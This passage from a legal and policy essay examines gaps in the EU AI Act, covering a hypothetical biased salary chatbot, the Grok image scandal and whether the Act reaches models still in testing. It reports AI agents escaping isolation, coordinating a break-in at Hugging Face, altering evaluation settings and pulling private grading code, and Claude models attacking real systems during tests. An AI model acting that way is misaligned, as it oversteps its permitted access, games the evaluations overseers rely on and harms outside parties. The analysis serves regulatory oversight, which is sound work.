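To use invented figures, suppose a general chatbot advises people on what salary to ask for and suggests 3% less to women than to equally qualified men. If two million women follow the advice and would otherwise have earned €40,000 a year, each loses €1,200 a year, a combined €2.4 billion. No single user could detect the pattern, because each sees only their own answer.

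The chatbot probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III's hiring entry covers tools for recruiting and judging applicants, while the chatbot advises the applicants themselves. Its provider would then have no duty under the high-risk rules to look for the bias. The provider of the underlying model might have to consider the bias as a systemic risk, but could exclude it if older models gave equally biased advice.

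Legal research tools are an example of the gap. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that a LexisNexis tool gave false information in 17% of cases and a Thomson Reuters tool in 33%. Such tools may have improved since. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that helps lawyers do so.

Carey calls this gap between the rules for models and those for systems a blind spot. A model provider may be unable to make up for it. The provider can test for biased salary advice in general, but it doesn't know what instructions each customer has added or who uses the product. ALLAI similarly objects to exempting "similarly safe" models from outside testing, because even models with similar designs can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used.

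In 2023, lawmakers had a possible remedy in Spain's proposed category for general-purpose systems with at least 45 million users, but the proposal was abandoned. It would have covered a very popular chatbot even if the chatbot had no listed use, but it would have missed the legal research tools, which have far fewer users.

### Grok and the images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, more than two a second. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, adds that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

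On 14 January X announced that Grok's developer, xAI, had restricted image editing and blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in places where this is illegal, according to The News' *EU investigates Musk's X over whether Grok breached rules*. X didn't identify the places.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content and gender-based violence. It is also checking whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing Grok's functions. The Commission could fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

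Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its own inquiry on 17 February. According to JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images* (2026), the inquiry concerns duties under EU data protection law, including having a lawful basis for using personal data, building data protection into a product, and assessing the impact of risky processing in advance.

Lawmakers then added bans on AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material to the AI Act. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). They apply to AI systems regardless of how much computation went into training the underlying model.

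None of these measures relied on the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, although xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter. This is partly because the AI Office began enforcing the Act only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act's preamble also gives priority to the Digital Services Act when a model is part of a large platform. Hacker and colleagues note that the Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal would have left advance investigations of models in such platforms to the Commission's Digital Services Act team.

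xAI could also have argued that the risk wasn't specific to advanced models, because much simpler image models can make fake nudes. The Commission might have replied that Grok made it far easier. Such images were among the examples on the optional list of March 2025, so the drafters knew about the danger months before the scandal.

The case gives mixed support to the chairs' view that other laws handle these harms better. The Digital Services Act clearly covers them, and the Commission opened an investigation within weeks. But the Act also requires platforms to assess risks in advance, and Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In early December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation opened, Vergnolle described it as still unresolved.

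Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another ban or just better enforcement. Better enforcement would probably have helped more in Grok's case, since X already had a duty to assess the risk. But the ban also covers small "nudification" apps that aren't part of any large platform. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. The ban also covers systems that lack adequate precautions, so a regulator could ask directly about a similar product's safeguards without first deciding whether the model was among the most advanced.

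## Do the rules reach a model before it is released?

A model can harm outsiders before it has any customers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the systemic-risk duties covered that test, because one part of the AI Act exempts research and testing, while another requires providers to assess risks from development.

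### The exemptions for research and testing

Most of the Act's duties for model providers depend on placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not customers pay. Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before then. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a literal reading, an unreleased model can't pose systemic risk in the legal sense because it doesn't yet count as a general-purpose model.

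Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that they wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The exemptions also suit a law based on product safety, since a prototype is usually harmless until someone sells it. If the hospital's triage vendor tests an early version on old patient records and it misses half the heart attacks, no patient is hurt. Safety tests also need some protection, because testers have to let a model attempt dangerous things, and a company might look less hard for problems if each one it found put it in breach of the law.

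These reasons depend on the prototype staying inside the test environment. An agent that can write software and use a network may reach people who never agreed to take part in the test. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes models can be "meaningfully bounded at deployment". They were writing about agents in use, but the testing exemption relies on a similar assumption about models in the laboratory.

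The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. That definition fits a trial of the triage program on a real ward much better than an evaluation in which an agent was meant to stay in a closed environment but reached the live internet.

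Companies must still follow other EU law during research, so the exemption doesn't make a break-in lawful. But hacking offences generally require intent, and perhaps nobody at the company intended the break-in.

### The duties that seem to start earlier

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. According to Recital 110, these risks can arise throughout a model's life cycle. Providers may also have to notify the Commission about a model before its training ends, which suggests that the rules already cover the model at that stage.

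In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission counts a model's life cycle from the start of the main training run. Signatories of the Code accept that they should assess risks throughout that cycle, including before release and internal use.

Internal use is the hardest case, because a company's own engineers may work with a model for months before customers can. Under Recital 97, the duties shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The recital then excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. A company could hardly claim this exclusion for an unreleased model that writes the software for its commercial products, though it would have a better case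 if the model only suggested ideas for experiments.

The table follows an invented company through these stages.

| Stage | Reason to think the duties don't apply yet | Reason to think they do |
|---|---|---|
| The training run is about to pass 10^25 FLOP | The model isn't on the market (Article 3(63)) | The company must notify the Commission (Article 52) |
| Staff test the model in a closed environment | Testing before release is exempt (Article 2(8)) | Providers must assess risks from development (Article 55) |
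| Engineers use it to write the company's software | This may be a purely internal process (Recital 97) | The duties "always" apply to models with systemic risk (Recital 97) |
| The company sells access in the EU | None | The model is on the market |

One way to reconcile these texts is to read the duties as binding a company only if it releases the model. A company that does so would have to show that it had dealt with the risks that arose during development, so in practice it would have to start early. This reading respects the definition in Article 3(63), which is binding, whereas the word "always" is only in the preamble. But it leaves a serious gap, since a company could keep its most dangerous model for its own use without owing the AI Office an assessment.

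The Commission treats all versions a provider develops from one main training run as a single model, which might close part of the gap. If one version is on sale, a newer version still in testing is arguably part of a released model, so the exemptions wouldn't apply to tests of it. A model from a new training run would still be exempt until release, even if it were more powerful than the one on sale.

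### What happened in the summer of 2026

METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published its findings in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

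In another OpenAI incident, on 19 July, five agents ran commands on the company's research machines, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's account as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). This is close to a pure case of losing control of agents inside a laboratory.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, disclosed since 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was judging its own product. METR is an outside evaluator, but its investigation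 was brief.

OpenAI's agents fit the Code's definition of loss of control well, since they were supposed to be isolated but organised an attack together. Anthropic's cases fit less well, because human error explains more of what happened. Its models were pursuing their assigned tasks, but against real targets instead of simulated ones. Still, a more careful model would have stopped when it saw signs that the targets were real.

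The Commission uses the same term. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the experts who advise the AI Office held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about "incidents of loss of control of models". They also discussed AI that improves itself and how well people can monitor models.

The incidents support the decision to regulate models as well as uses. Annex III doesn't list cybersecurity evaluations, so the high-risk rules would not have applied. But the incidents are weaker evidence of systemic harm as the Act defines it, which requires a significant impact on the EU's market and harm that can spread at scale. A few break-ins probably fall short of that, even if they reveal a tendency that could cause much more damage in a stronger model. The incidents also give little reason to think that the Code's procedures are enough, because both companies had signed it.

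### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request information and documents, access models to evaluate them, and require a company to correct problems or reduce risks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says independent evaluators can also access source code.

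The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. A company therefore risks a fine if it refuses to answer because it thinks a test was exempt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August covers the procedure, including rules on choosing independent experts, opening and closing cases, and letting companies respond to preliminary findings.

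Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is correct only if the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't fine it for what happened in July, because the power to impose fines began after the break-in, even though the duties had applied since August 2025. Failures that continued into August would be easier to punish.

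The AI Office also has to find out what happens inside the companies. It had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted more than twice as many people in that unit. The European Commission has launched a tool that lets people who work with providers securely report possible violations. Such reports could matter a great deal for models that nobody outside the company can use.

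According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. The notice may have come after the blog post, or Benifei may not have known about it. A cautious company might also send such a notice without accepting that the Act requires one.

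### When did the first requests go out?

Press accounts give two dates for the Commission's first requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in late August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which matches Mätzler's date of 24 August. By 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to dozens of companies.

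The first requests therefore went out in August. In mid-October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. These may have been follow-up requests, but Virkkunen's remarks that month don't confirm it. In Dublin on 14 October, she spoke of requests the Office had already sent but did not name any companies.

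Virkkunen had told the scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission therefore seems to consider containment part of its remit, and containment matters most during tests.

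### The dispute over the Act's reach

According to Constantin, lawyers have objected that the research exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports, however, that the Commission's Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission wouldn't say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although this could decide whether the exemptions apply.

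The lawyers have the stronger argument on the wording, because Article 2(8) mentions testing. The Commission's best response is probably to focus on models the companies have already released. If the agents ran on a version of one of those models, poor containment could be a failure to assess the risks of a model the Act clearly covers. If they ran on an entirely new model, the Commission would have to rely on Article 55's reference to development, and its case would be much weaker.

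Stanciuc summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests. Opening an investigation wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law. If the Commission imposed a fine, the company could challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, and the judges might then have to decide when the duties begin.

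### What would the 2019 requirements have asked?

In Dublin, Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Her statement is close to the first of the seven requirements. The expert group also avoided the problem of timing, because it wanted developers to apply the requirements throughout an AI system's life cycle, which in its Guidelines included research, design and limited trials.

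A developer following the Guidelines would have had to ask useful questions before these tests. Under technical robustness and safety, it would have considered what harm the agents could do and prepared a way to stop them. Under human oversight, it would have needed stricter testing and governance because nobody can follow 1,200 agents at once. Under accountability, it would have considered how an outside organisation such as Hugging Face could report harm and obtain redress.

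The group's approach of assessing a system in its setting would have been particularly useful in Anthropic's case, because the faulty internet connection was part of the test environment and someone who examined only the model would have missed it. The Code deals with this partly by having providers consider what a model has access to.

But the Guidelines set no limit at which a company should cancel a test, just as they set none for weapons or cyberattacks, and the company could have kept its answers private. The AI Office can at least demand answers from companies that already sell models in the EU, even if a court later decides that the tests themselves were exempt.
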